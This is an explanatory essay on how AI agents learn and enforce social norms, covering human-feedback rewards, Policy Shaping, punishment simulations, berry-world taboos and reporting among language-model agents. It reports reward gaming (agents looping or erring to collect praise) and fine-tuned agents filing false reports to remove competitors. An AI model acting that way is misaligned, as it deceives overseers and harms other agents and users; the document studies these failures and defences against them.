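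The difference can ruin the training. Suppose a villager wants the agent to walk home from the orchard, which takes four steps. She gives it +1 for each step towards home and, as a mild rebuke, −0.5 for each step away. An agent that walks straight home collects 4 points. An agent that steps forwards and back for 40 steps gains 20 points and loses 10, so it ends up with 10 points but is still in the orchard. If the agent is trying to collect reward, the second policy is better. The villager meant that forward was right and back was wrong, and an agent that understood this would walk straight home.

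She could prevent the loop by making each rebuke as large as the praise. But that requires her to think like the designer of a reward function and check the total reward for every possible round trip, and people who see themselves as commenting on an action have no reason to do that. They may also stop praising the agent once it has learned what they wanted. An agent trying to collect reward then gets less of it, and may go back to making mistakes so that the villager starts teaching again.

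### Counting approvals as evidence

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) proposed a method that avoids the loop. Earlier systems converted people's feedback into rewards or values and then derived a policy from them. *Policy Shaping* treats feedback as a direct label on the policy, so approval counts as evidence that an action is right and disapproval as evidence that it is wrong.

Let C be the probability that a label is correct, and let D be the number of approvals an action has received in a given state minus the number of disapprovals. The probability that the action is right is then

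$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{C^{D}}{C^{D} + (1-C)^{D}}$$

This follows from Bayes' rule if the action is equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand and each label is correct or mistaken independently of the others. Each approval multiplies the odds that the action is right by C/(1−C), and each disapproval divides them by the same amount, so the final odds depend only on the difference between the two counts.

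With C = 0.8 and D = 3, the numerator is 0.8 cubed, or 0.512. The other term in the denominator is 0.2 cubed, or 0.008, so the probability is 0.512/0.520, or about 0.985. With no labels, or equal numbers of approvals and disapprovals, the probability is 0.5. With three more disapprovals than approvals, it falls to 0.015. If C is 0.5, people are labelling at random, and the probability stays at 0.5 whatever labels they give.

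More praise makes the agent surer that an action is right, but doesn't increase the action's value. The villager's agent gains nothing by stepping back and forth, because a hundred approvals for forward steps and a hundred rebukes for backward ones only make it more certain that it should go forward. Treating praise and rebukes as labels is also closer to what Knoks and Slavkovik found missing from rewards, since labels mark actions as right or wrong instead of only adding to a total.

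The agent can multiply these probabilities by those it has learned from its ordinary reward. Suppose its own earnings lead it to choose the neighbour's trees 70% of the time and its own trees 30% of the time. After three net disapprovals of choosing the neighbour's trees and three net approvals of choosing its own, the products are about 0.011 and 0.295. Rescaled to add up to 1, they give a 3.5% chance that the agent goes to the neighbour's trees.

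The labels don't record how wrong an action is, so an agent that must either take an apple or let a child go hungry may find both options marked "wrong" and have no way to rank them. A label on a single action also can't capture the rule at the two gates, where passing on the left is right only if the agent passed on the left before.

A developer also has to be careful about what counts as a label. If 80 out of 100 responders accept $2 and the agent reads each acceptance as approval, D is 60 and the agent becomes almost certain that $2 is the right offer. But many of those 80 people may have thought the offer was shabby and accepted it because they wanted the money. In the ultimatum game, an acceptance is weak evidence of approval because the responder gets money for accepting. A refusal is fairly clear evidence of disapproval, since the responder gives up that money.

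### When the labellers hold different norms

This formula treats a label that disagrees with the others as a mistake. That is reasonable when people are teaching a robot to find its way out of a maze, where one move is better and somebody may press the wrong button, but much less so when they are judging whether the robot may pick up fallen fruit from a neighbour's land.

Suppose 100 villagers judge this, and 60 approve while 40 object. D is 20, and with C = 0.8 the formula puts the chance that the action is wrong at less than one in a trillion. But if 80% of labels were correct, the villagers should have split about 80 to 20 one way or the other, which suggests that the model doesn't fit. Lowering C to 0.6 matches the split, but the chance that the action is wrong is still only about one in 3,300. The formula also uses only the difference between approvals and disapprovals, so with C = 0.8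 an action with 50 approvals and 47 disapprovals gets the same 0.985 as one with three approvals and no disapprovals.

In effect, the agent has become sure of which side has the majority. People might decide to let the majority settle such questions, but that choice about how to combine their judgements is already built into the formula, which treats the minority's labels as mistakes. The formula also counts labels instead of people, so one villager who scolds the agent 30 times outweighs 20 who each approve once.

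Asking the same people again would help distinguish error from disagreement. If each villager objects on about 40% of occasions, the objections look like noise around a shared view, similar to the noise Boerstler and colleagues found in answers about kidney patients. If the same 40 villagers object every time, they hold a different norm. The developer could then keep a separate count for each group, as MORAL keeps a separate reward for each demonstrator. With ten labels from each group at C = 0.8, the agent would be nearly certain that the action is right by one group's norm and wrong by the other's. The villagers would still have to decide which norm the agent should follow on whose land.

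## Agents that learn norms from punishment, and where a human target could enter

Agents that share an orchard could punish one another for breaking a norm, so people would not have to watch every tree. Researchers have studied how groups of simulated agents learn to do this. In the main experiments, the norm came from the designers or from chance, and nobody asked people what the agents should punish.

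### Why punishing is a dilemma of its own

In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt the political scientist Robert Axelrod's influential 1986 simulation of how norms arise and collapse. Twenty agents take turns choosing whether to defect. An agent that defects gains 3 points and makes each of the other 19 lose 1. Each of the others sees the defection with a probability the defector knows beforehand, and any agent that sees it can give up 2 points to make the defector lose 9.

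An agent's strategy consists of two numbers, boldness and vengefulness. The agent defects if its boldness is higher than the chance of being seen, and its vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a defection it sees. After every four rounds, the agents with the highest scores leave two copies of themselves and those with the lowest leave none. Strategies occasionally mutate at random.

Punishing creates a second social dilemma because the punisher loses points. Suppose one punishment prevents exactly one later defection. The punisher loses 2 points to save 1, while the 18 agents who did nothing save 1 point each. Agents that leave the punishing to others therefore tend to do better, so vengefulness declines and defecting becomes safe. When Galan and Izquierdo ran this model 1,000 times, the norm almost always collapsed.

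Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, a norm of punishing those who see a defection and fail to punish it. As before, the punisher loses 2 points and the target loses 9. The norm against defecting took hold in all five of Axelrod's runs, which lasted 100 generations each. Galan and Izquierdo ran this version 1,000 times for a million generations and found that the norm usually collapsed in the long run.

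### How large a sanction has to be

As with the fines in the orchard, a sanction has to make up for the violations that nobody notices. If a violation is worth 3 points and others detect it half the time, the sanction has to exceed 6. This assumes that everyone who detects a violation punishes it. If they do so only half the time, the sanction has to exceed 12. In general, a sanction s deters a violation worth g if

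$$q\,v\,s > g$$

where q is the probability that someone detects the violation and v is the probability that they then punish it.

The value of v depends on whether punishing is worth the trouble. If punishing costs c and brings a reward r, and others notice a failure to punish with probability p and fine it m, then a selfish witness punishes only if

$$r + p\,m > c$$

If punishing a defector lowers the punisher's payoff by 2 and brings no reward, and half of all failures to punish are noticed, the fine for standing by has to exceed 4. But imposing that fine also lowers the punisher's payoff, so agents need a reason to impose it too. Axelrod's model avoids this problem by using a single number, vengefulness, for both kinds of punishment, so an agent that punishes defectors also punishes bystanders. Galan and Izquierdo think the norm is unlikely to last without this link, because agents that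 followed the norm and left its enforcement to others would do better.

The same arithmetic helps to explain why the metanorm fails in the long run. When every agent is fully vengeful, a defector gets 4 points ahead of the others before any punishment, because it gains 3 and each of them loses 1. If each of the 19 others sees the defection with probability S, the defector loses an average of 171S to punishment, and each of the others loses an average of 2S by punishing. The defector falls behind once 169S exceeds 4, so agents come to defect only when S is below 4/169, or about 2.4%.

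At that point, the few remaining defections are very hard to see, and so is a failure to punish them. An agent that ignores a defection saves 2 points but could lose 9 to each of 18 possible witnesses. If each witness has less than about a 1.2% chance of noticing, ignoring the defection loses fewer points on average than punishing it. Forgiving agents then spread, boldness rises again, and the norm collapses.

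When defecting gained an agent 10 points instead of 3, the norm held in almost all runs. More visible defections kept the metanorm in use. When Galan and Izquierdo divided the cost and the size of the bystander's punishment by ten, the norm soon collapsed. They consider the smaller amounts more realistic, because people who grumble at a latecomer rarely grumble as much at colleagues who kept quiet.

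### A taboo on a harmless berry

Some people give up money to punish others even without such a threat, as responders do when they refuse an unfair offer in the ultimatum game. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) gave their agents a similar motive by rewarding them for punishing, which made r larger than c in the second formula.

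The agents gather berries in a small two-dimensional world. They start knowing nothing and learn from the pixels around them and the points they receive. Each population has 12 agents, eight of which play together in each episode of 1,000 steps. There are 24 types of berry, each worth 4 points, and one of them is poisonous. After a delay of 100 steps, the poison cuts the value of every later berry to 1 point. An agent that eats 30 berries while poisoned loses 90 points, but by then it has done so much else that it can hardly work out which berry poisoned it.

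Any agent can fire a beam at another, which takes 20 points from the shooter and 35 from the target. Eating a taboo berry marks an agent with a change of colour that the others can see but it cannot. Hitting a marked agent removes the mark and earns the shooter an extra 35 points, for a net gain of 15. Since the target still loses 35, the group loses 20 points overall.

Köster and colleagues compared three sets of rules:

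| Taboo berries | Did agents learn to avoid the poison? | Total points for the group, including the cost of punishing |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | Lowest once the early learning was over |
| The poisonous one | Yes | Higher |
| The poisonous one and a harmless one | Yes, faster and more thoroughly | Highest for a period in the middle of training |

The taboo on the poisonous berry helped because the punishment usually came sooner than the poison's effects. By the deterrence formula, a 35-point penalty outweighs a 4-point berry once the chance of being punished exceeds about 11%. Köster and colleagues call the taboo on the harmless berry a "silly rule". It also helped, even though agents gave up good food and spent points enforcing it, and the researchers explain this benefit by the order in which agents learn.

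Agents have to learn to punish before they can learn to comply, because a taboo that nobody enforces has no effect on them. Punishing requires the same skill whatever the taboo, since an agent has to recognise a marked agent, chase it and hit it. A second taboo leads to more violations early on, which gives agents more practice at punishing. Once they punish reliably, they quickly learn which berries to avoid, including the poisonous one.

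Tests on single agents support this explanation. The researchers put copies of the agents from 20 points in training each in a room containing only one object. Agents from populations with two taboos punished a marked agent sooner and avoided the poisonous berry more than agents from populations with one. Among the 15 populations with one taboo, those that punished more in early training spent much less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). Among the 15 with two taboos, the correlation was only −0.39, which could be due to chance.

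The benefit of the silly rule was also temporary. The researchers divided training into ten periods, and the difference in points was statistically significant in the fourth, fifth and sixth. After a correction for ten comparisons, it remained significant in the fourth and fifth. If a designer could give agents another way to practise punishing, such as marking agents at random in a training ground, the agents might get the same benefit without a ban on a harmless berry.

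The designers chose which berries were taboo and provided the infallible marks and the generous reward for acting on them. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show how the marks or the reward could arise. This limitation is useful to anyone who wants agents to enforce a human norm, because it separates how a norm is enforced from what the norm is, but it also means that the agents will enforce a bad list of taboos as readily as a good one.

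People's lists can contain silly rules of their own. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* describes experiments in which participants passed information along a chain of teachers and learners. Those at the start heard that some action, such as eating a poisonous berry, was inadvisable. By the fourth generation, participants inferred that it was forbidden and that offenders should be punished. Teachers had increasingly left out the facts and passed on only commands, which learners took to be moral rules. A developer who asks people only what is forbidden may therefore collect a lot of old advice, so it would help to ask why it is forbidden as well.

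### Learning from everyone's sanctions

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), agents work out what counts as a violation from the punishments they see, rather than from a ready-made list. Every agent can see a record of all punishments in the group. Whenever one agent has another within range of its punishment beam, the record shows what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval, and not firing counts as approval.

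Each agent trains a classifier on this record. The classifier takes in a view of another agent and estimates the probability p that the group would punish it. The agent then receives an extra reward for punishing as the group would:

$$\Omega = \begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if it punishes and } p \ge 0.5 \\ -\beta & \text{if it punishes and } p < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if it does not punish} \end{cases}$$

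In the main experiments, β was twice α, so an agent lost twice as much reward for a wrongful punishment as it gained for a correct one. The agents also still received their ordinary rewards for eating, and they had an incentive to avoid whatever the others punished.

In one of the two test worlds, 16 agents eat red, green and blue berries and can replant bushes in any colour. Berries of a given colour grow faster the more of them there are, so everyone benefits if the group settles on one colour. Half the agents get double points from red berries and half from green, and nobody prefers blue. Planting takes time that an agent could spend eating. Agents take on the colour they last planted and turn grey after eating, so those that eat without planting are easy to recognise.

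Groups with the classifier settled more firmly on a single colour and earned more total points than groups without it, even after penalties. They did not punish less, so the gain must have come from punishing different things. The classifier also raised the group's earnings in the other world, where agents have to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up.

Which colour a group chose depended on accidents early in training. If a few agents happened to plant blue and punish those who didn't, the classifiers learned the pattern and the extra reward strengthened it. Some groups ended up with a stable, well-enforced norm of growing mostly blue berries, although every agent would have been better off with red or green. Vinitsky and colleagues consider this realistic, since many human norms are arbitrary or worse.

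The researchers had to stop training the classifiers after 50 million steps, because when training continued, the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell again. They are not sure why, but one possible reason is that a successful norm removes the behaviour it forbids. The classifier then gets no new examples of that behaviour and stops classifying it as wrong. Agents that learned only from punishments they had seen themselves did better than agents without a classifier, but worse than those with access to the full record.

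Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that people could add to the same record, for example by honking at self-driving cars or leaving one-star reviews. However, the record counts a lack of punishment as approval. To compensate, the appendix describes giving punished cases the same total weight in training as the far more numerous unpunished ones, so the classifier marks an act as disapproved if others punish it more often than they punish acts on average.

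Suppose drivers honk at 1% of passing cars overall and at 3% of cars that block a junction. The classifier would give blocking a junction about a 75% probability of disapproval, although 97% of those cars drew no honks. That seems sensible, because most people don't bother to honk. But raw sanctions reflect people's impatience and prejudice as well as their norms. If drivers honk at 1.5% of old cars, the classifier would give driving an old car about a 60% probability of disapproval, and the agents would start punishing people for it.

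### Inferring the rule behind the behaviour

A newcomer to a village can often work out what is forbidden without being punished, by noticing what people could do but never do. Kasenberg and Scheutz's learner works in much the same way. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that also reason like this. Each agent assumes that the others pursue their own interests within a shared set of rules, and infers which rules best explain their behaviour.

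The rules are explicit statements, either prohibitions or obligations. A prohibition forbids something at all times, such as moving onto a square with apples in someone else's territory. An obligation requires an agent to achieve something within a certain time once a condition holds. For example, an agent in the cleaner role must clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% polluted. Each agent has a prior probability for every candidate rule and updates it using Bayes' theorem after watching the others.

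Suppose a newcomer starts with a 5% probability that taking other people's apples is forbidden. It assumes that someone who passes a neighbour's apple would leave it alone 95% of the time if the rule holds and 40% of the time if it doesn't. Each person who leaves an apple alone multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. After five such people, the newcomer puts the probability of the rule at 80%. If the sixth person takes an apple, the odds shrink by a factor of 12, and the probability falls to 25%.

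This belief affects what the newcomer does through a cost of breaking norms, which comes from the agent's own reward function and requires no punisher. For a single rule, the agent's reward for an act a becomes

$$R'(a) = R(a) - P(\text{rule}) \times C \times \text{violation}(a)$$

where violation(a) is 1 if the act breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. Suppose the neighbour's apple brings one coin more than the agent's own and C is 3. At a probability of 80%, the expected cost is 2.4 coins and the agent leaves the apple. At 25%, the cost is 0.75 and the agent takes it. Because adding up the costs for every possible set of rules would take too long, the agents in the experiments used a shortcut. They either obeyed every rule above a certain probability, or drew a set of rules at random according to their beliefs and followed it for a while.

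According to Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, this takes orders of magnitude less experience than learning norms from sanctions by trial and error. The norms also survived when new agents gradually replaced the experienced ones, and groups whose members began with different beliefs could converge on a shared set of rules. The agents learn quickly partly because the researchers gave them knowledge of how their world works and the terms in which possible rules are expressed. The experienced agents also started with strong beliefs in rules the researchers had picked.

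Assuming a single shared set of rules causes problems in a divided village, as assuming a shared standard did with the like-minded teachers. If half the villagers take fallen fruit and half leave it for the owner, the agent will probably conclude that there is no rule, though half the village would disagree.

### Where people's judgements could go in

In all three systems, the mechanism for enforcing or complying with a norm is separate from the norm's content, so a developer could keep the mechanism and get the content from people. A developer could do this in four places.

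| Part of the system | Where it comes from now | What one could ask people |
|---|---|---|
| The labels that say what is a violation | The designers, in the berry world of Köster and colleagues; the agents' own early punishments, in the work of Vinitsky and colleagues | Should others disapprove of what this agent did? |
| The prior probability of each rule | The designers, in the work of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan | Which of these rules should hold here? |
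| The size of the sanction | The designers | What is the most an agent should lose for this? |
| The choice of who sanctions | Any agent within range | Who, if anyone, should respond? |

The labels are the easiest part to replace. A developer could show people short clips from the agents' point of view and train the classifier on their verdicts instead of on the agents' punishments. Respondents could state their approval, so silence would no longer count as an answer. The norm would also no longer depend on which berries a few agents happened to plant first. A stored set of human verdicts might solve the problem of forgetting, because it would still contain examples of behaviour that the agents had given up. If every respondent's verdict had equal weight, the threshold of 0.5 would amount to majority rule. A developer could raise it to 0.8 so that agents punish only what four out of five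 people condemn.

The prior over rules takes more care, because in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's system it is a belief about which rules people follow. Suppose 80 of 100 villagers say that nobody should take other people's apples, and the developer sets the prior to 80%. With the numbers from before, a single theft would lower the agent's belief that people follow the rule to 25%, and the agent might start stealing as well. An agent meant to do what the villagers think is right shouldn't start stealing because it saw one theft. The developer could keep the villagers' verdict on the rule fixed and let the agent learn from observation only how they apply it, for example where one garden ends and the next begins.

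The penalty people consider fair can be too small to deter. Taking a neighbour's apple gains the agent one coin. If the villagers think nobody should lose more than 1.5 coins for an apple, and half of all thefts go unnoticed, a thief loses at most 0.75 coins per theft on average, which is less than the coin gained, so the agent keeps stealing. The villagers would have to accept a harsher fine, watch the trees more closely or put up with some theft. The designers of the berry world avoided this problem by setting the penalty at nearly nine times the berry's value. Respondents might well find that excessive, especially for a harmless berry.

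The fine needed to deter theft also depends on who may impose it. Suppose four villagers, including the owner, each have an independent 30% chance of noticing a theft, and the thief pays only one fine. If any of them may impose it, the chance of a fine is 76%, and a fine of just over 1.3 coins is enough to deter. If only the owner may impose it, the chance is 30%, and the fine has to exceed 3.3 coins. Leaving enforcement to the owner therefore means either higher fines or more theft.

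In the berry world, punishing a violator earns an agent a reward worth almost four berries, so agents gain when others break the rules. They cannot tempt each other into violations there, but agents in a richer setting might learn to do so to collect the reward. Respondents should therefore also judge how agents behave as enforcers. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* points out that informal rules about enforcement vary substantially across societies, so answers from one place may not suit another.

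### An experiment that would connect the parts

None of these three studies took the norm from people and then tested whether the agents' behaviour matched what people wanted. An experiment could do this in a simulated orchard with a few hundred respondents. Half of them would watch clips of agents and answer the four questions in the table. The researchers would use their verdicts to train the classifier, and their other answers to set the fines and decide who may impose them. They would then train several groups of agents under these rules.

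Some comparison groups would learn from labels written by the designers, and others from the respondents' labels shuffled at random among the clips. The shuffled labels are needed because agents in the berry world learned to respect a pointless taboo, so good compliance alone would not show that what the respondents' labels said made any difference. The remaining respondents would then watch the trained groups without knowing how each had learned, and say whether they approved of the agents' ordinary behaviour and of their punishments. The human labels would have worked if these respondents preferred the groups trained on the unshuffled labels to the comparison groups.

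One more comparison would show whether punishment among agents is worth having. In some groups, the researchers could remove the punishment beam and subtract the classifier's disapproval directly from each agent's reward. If these groups did just as well, a developer who controls all the agents would have little reason to have them punish each other. Punishment would still be useful among agents with different owners, such as cars from competing companies, where nobody can change every agent's reward. Vinitsky and colleagues designed their system for that situation.

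### Moral rewards written by designers

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, wrote rewards for agents based on several moral theories, without asking people for their judgements. Two agents play 10,000 rounds of a social dilemma, and each sees what both did in the round before. A moral agent learns from its moral reward instead of the points it wins. The simplest example is the "deontological" agent, which follows a norm of not defecting against someone who has just cooperated:

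$$R = \begin{cases} -\xi & \text{if it defects and the other cooperated last round} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The researchers set ξ to 5, close to the highest payoff in the games. Since this agent doesn't receive the payoffs, any positive value would make the same policies optimal. The penalty works like a sanction that has perfect detection and doesn't reduce anyone else's payoff, which real punishers can't provide.

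The other rewards use the payoffs in different ways. The "utilitarian" agent receives the sum of both players' points. The "kindness" agent receives 5 whenever it cooperates. The "equality" agent receives 1 minus the difference between the two payoffs divided by their sum, so it gets 1 if both players earn the same. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs given earlier and repeated in the selfish agent's row, these formulas give the following rewards for a single round:

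| Agent | Other cooperates: cooperate / defect | Other defects: cooperate / defect | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3 / 4 | 1 / 2 | Always defect |
| Utilitarian | 6 / 5 | 5 / 4 | Always cooperate |
| Deontological (judged by the other's last move) | 0 / −5 | 0 / 0 | Cooperate with a cooperator; no preference otherwise |
| Kindness | 5 / 0 | 5 / 0 | Always cooperate |
| Equality | 1 / 0.4 | 0.4 / 1 | Do what the other does |

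The utilitarian and kindness agents are easy to exploit. Against a selfish partner who always defects, each keeps cooperating and earns 1 point a round while the partner earns 4. Tennant and colleagues give this risk as a reason to study how different moral agents interact, since building a single theory into every agent could create a society of the defenceless and those who exploit them. Only the equality agent has a clear reason to answer defection with defection. Doing so cuts the partner's payoff from 4 to 2, which punishes the partner even though the agent is only evening out the scores. The deontological reward doesn't determine whether an agent retaliates against a defector, so that depends on how its training happens to go.

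They also define a mixed agent that gives equality a weight of β and kindness the remaining weight, with the kindness reward rescaled to a maximum of 1. Against a defector, cooperating gives a reward of 1 − 0.6β and defecting gives β, so the agent cooperates if β is below 0.625 and defects if it is above. They used a β of 0.5 for their main results and tried other weights in an appendix. The same three researchers extended this approach to language-model agents in 2025.

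Given a concrete case, most people could say whether an agent should forgive someone who cheats it, even if they had never heard of β. Their answers would show whether the weight should be above or below 0.625. They might also show that no fixed weight is adequate, because many people would forgive a first offence and retaliate after the third, while this agent remembers only the last round.

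## Language-model agents under norms written by people

A developer had to turn a norm into rewards, labels or logic before the agents in the berry world and the orchard could use it. An agent built on a language model can read the norm as people wrote it. Researchers have tested whether such agents follow a norm when doing so puts them at a disadvantage, and whether they enforce it fairly on others.

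### When the right act pays less

In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) put nine language models into social dilemmas with a moral side. In one, the model runs a company that competes with a single rival for users, each worth one unit of profit. If both companies respect privacy, they split the users evenly, so in a month with 100 potential users each earns 50. If only one trains its product on private data, it gets 75% of the users and earns 75, while its rival earns 25. If both do, the scandal cuts the number of new users that month to 60, and each earns 30. Violating privacy therefore earns a company more whatever its rival does.

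The other scenarios involve a contract to report earnings truthfully to a business partner and a choice between a cheap, polluting household cleaner and a safe one. Each scenario also has a public goods game version, in which players decide how much to put into a pool that grows before they share it equally.

The researchers themselves defined cooperation as the moral choice. By that standard, the share of moral actions ranged from 7.9% for Qwen-3-235B-A22B to 76.3% for GPT-4o-mini. All nine models cooperated more in the moral setting than in a neutral version of the games. GPT-4o, for example, cooperated 68.1% of the time, up from 20.1% in the neutral version. Every model cooperated less when a low payoff could end the game early.

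This score counts retaliation as immoral, which many people would dispute. Half of the opponents in the main experiments always cooperated and half always defected, so a model that always copied its opponent's last move would score about 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 55.8% and copied its opponent's last move more often than any other model. People might excuse some of the actions scored as immoral, but nobody asked them whether they would.

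### Paying to punish

A public goods game also tests enforcement if players can pay to punish one another. In an invented example, four players have 20 tokens each, and whatever they contribute to a shared pool grows by 60% and is split equally among them. If they all contribute everything, each ends up with 32 tokens. A player who keeps his 20 while the others contribute everything ends up with 44 and leaves them with 24 each. He gains 12 tokens by free-riding, so a punishment must take more than 12 tokens from him to make it unprofitable.

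In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), language models choose before each round whether to join a group with sanctions or one without. In the group with sanctions, a member can spend one token to take three from a low contributor or to give one to a high contributor. At that rate, the other three players in the example would have to spend just over four tokens in total.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* reports that Llama-3.3-70B, which doesn't reason at length before it answers, contributed about 90% of what it could, while OpenAI's o1 and o3 series, which do reason at length, averaged about 40%. Llama chose the group with sanctions up to 99% of the time, compared with 28% for o1-mini. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested models in six games of cooperation and punishment and found that the reasoning models cooperated less and did less to enforce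 norms.

All these models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. The results still show a risk in leaving enforcement to the agents, because a model that infers that contributing lowers its own payoff can infer the same about punishing.

### Agents that report one another

Punishers in those games give up some of their own payoff, whereas on many real platforms people lose nothing by reporting a rival and may even gain. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) simulates this second situation in three competitive settings, each lasting up to 15 rounds. Every agent has the norms in its instructions and may report any other agent for breaking them.

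| Setting | What earns reward | Source of the norms | One of the norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing on social media | Votes from 64 simulated users | Meta's advertising policies | Don't misrepresent a product |
| Competing chatbots | Winning a vote of five simulated users against another agent's answer | OpenAI's usage policies and terms of use | Don't spread misinformation |
| Fishing in a shared lake | The number of fish caught | A code of conduct from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) | Keep fish populations healthy for the long term |

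People wrote these policies, but for other purposes. Ye and Steinhardt condensed them into lists of five to nine rules and did not ask anyone whether the rules suited AI agents, what penalty a violation deserved, or who should impose it. The users who vote are also language models.

Half of the agents in each population were "bad", and the researchers made these in two ways. In some runs, they fine-tuned the bad agents on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to marketing, chatbots or fishing, and the matching good agents on sound advice and secure code. In other runs, they prompted the bad agents to win by any means, and sometimes also suggested misusing the reports.

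### Why removing every reported agent fails

Under the simplest rule, an agent that is reported once is removed for the rest of the game and earns nothing more. In the marketing setting, 16 agents share at most 64 votes a round, an average of four each. If eight agents are removed, the average for those remaining rises to eight. An agent therefore gains from the removal of any competitor, guilty or not, and under this rule it risks nothing by making a false report.

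The fine-tuned bad agents exploited this although nobody had trained them to. One wrote that it would report a direct competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition". In the marketing and chatbot settings, the bad agents filed a much higher share of false reports than the good agents, and the rule removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. Ye and Steinhardt found the same pattern when they repeated the test with a different model, GPT-OSS-120B.

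In the fishing setting, the fine-tuned agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to self-interest, since an agent that overfishes harms everyone who depends on the lake, while one that holds back harms no one. The explanation fits the three settings, though three is a small sample. Agents prompted to win at all costs reported others so indiscriminately that most agents were gone within three rounds.

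### Keeping score of the reporters

An obvious fix is to check each report before acting on it. Ye and Steinhardt used a very small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, for this because a large one would cost too much at scale. This helps, but an agent whose false report fails the check can file another in the next round. They also tried removing any agent whose report fails, which deters liars but punishes an honest mistake as heavily as repeated lying.

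Their better solution gives each agent a reputation that depends on its whole record. Let v be the number of its reports that the checker has upheld and f the number it has rejected. In the simpler version, the reputation is

$$\rho = \frac{2 + v}{3 + v + f}$$

A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. When an agent reports another, its reputation is added to the target's suspicion score, and the checker looks at the case only when that score reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is therefore enough, while an agent with a bad record needs support from others or has to report the same target repeatedly. After a check, the reputation of each agent that contributed to the score goes up or down, and the score returns to zero.

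An agent can get around this by mixing true reports with false ones. With two upheld reports for every rejected one, it keeps its starting reputation forever. The final version therefore makes each rejected report cost more than the one before:

$$\rho = \frac{2 + v}{3 + v + 3\,(1 + 2 + \dots + f)}$$

| Rejected reports | Reputation, simpler version | Upheld reports needed to return to 2/3 | Reputation, growing penalties | Upheld reports needed to return to 2/3 |
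|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.33 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.17 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 6 | 0.10 | 36 |

An agent that files 300 reports can include 100 false ones without falling below 2/3 under the simpler version, but only nine under the growing penalties. A false report only reduces the weight of that agent's later reports and never removes the agent, so an honest agent can keep reporting after a mistake.

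To compare the rules, Ye and Steinhardt plotted the share of violators removed (the true-positive rate) against the share of compliant agents removed (the false-positive rate) over the rounds. They divided the area under this curve by the area that random removals would give, so a score of 1 is no better than chance. The first three columns of figures are for fine-tuned bad agents. The last column gives each rule's worst score across all 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent.

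| Rule | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Worst of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every reported agent | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Check each report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Check, and remove reporters who fail | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| Reputation, simpler version | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| Reputation, growing penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

The best rule had half the false-positive rate of the simplest one at the same true-positive rate. Growing penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. In eight of the 12, they needed less checking than the rule that checks every report. Small gaps in the table mean little because each score is an average of only eight runs. In a later test with four runs, the marketing score for growing penalties was 3.40 instead of 2.76.

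The growing penalties also have a drawback that would hardly show in 15 rounds. Any agent with a constant share of rejected reports eventually loses its reputation, even if the mistakes are the checker's. If an agent's reports are all true but the checker wrongly rejects one in ten, its reputation is back at 2/3 after 20 reports and down to 0.36 after 100. A platform that ran for years would gradually come to disregard its most diligent reporters. It could prevent this by letting old rejections expire, but liars would then regain their influence too. Ye and Steinhardt's mathematical analysis leaves out errors by the checker.

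### Who decides what a violation is

Every error rate in this experiment depends on a judge model's verdicts on which agents broke the norms. Ye and Steinhardt used gpt-5-mini as the judge and compared its verdicts with those of a more expensive judge based on gpt-5.4. The two agreed on 88.8% of agents in the marketing setting, 80.8% in the chatbot setting and 81.5% in the fishing setting. They would have agreed on a little over half by chance, given how often each found violations.

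The cheaper judge was mostly too lenient, missing between a fifth and a quarter of the agents that the stronger judge flagged as violators. Ye and Steinhardt therefore call their violation rates conservative. But the errors also affect the comparison between the rules, because when a rule removes an agent whose violation the judge missed, that agent is counted as compliant and wrongly removed. Both judges are language models, and no person checked either, so we don't know how often people would have agreed with them.

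The disagreement may come partly from the vagueness of the norms. In the fishing setting, an agent may catch up to 100 fish a round, but the norms require it to fish sustainably and err on the side of conservation, without giving a number. The lake produces at most 225 new fish a round, or about 11 for each of 20 agents. An agent that takes 15 might be breaking the norm, or it might expect others to take less. The stronger judge found violations by 335 of the 480 fishing agents, although half of the population was supposed to be good. Some of those agents may have misbehaved, and some may have interpreted the norms differently from the judge.

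### A norm that nobody states

In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed this vagueness by writing 50 exact norms, but hid them from the agent. The agent joins a simulated community as a newcomer and has to work out the norm from what others do and what they are sanctioned for. The norms are deliberately arbitrary, like the taboo on the harmless berry, so that a model can't rely on customs it already knows.

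The norms fall into four types. Access norms limit where an agent may go, procedure norms govern how or when it may act, coordination norms set the shape of a queue, and allocation norms determine who may use a shared space, seat or door.

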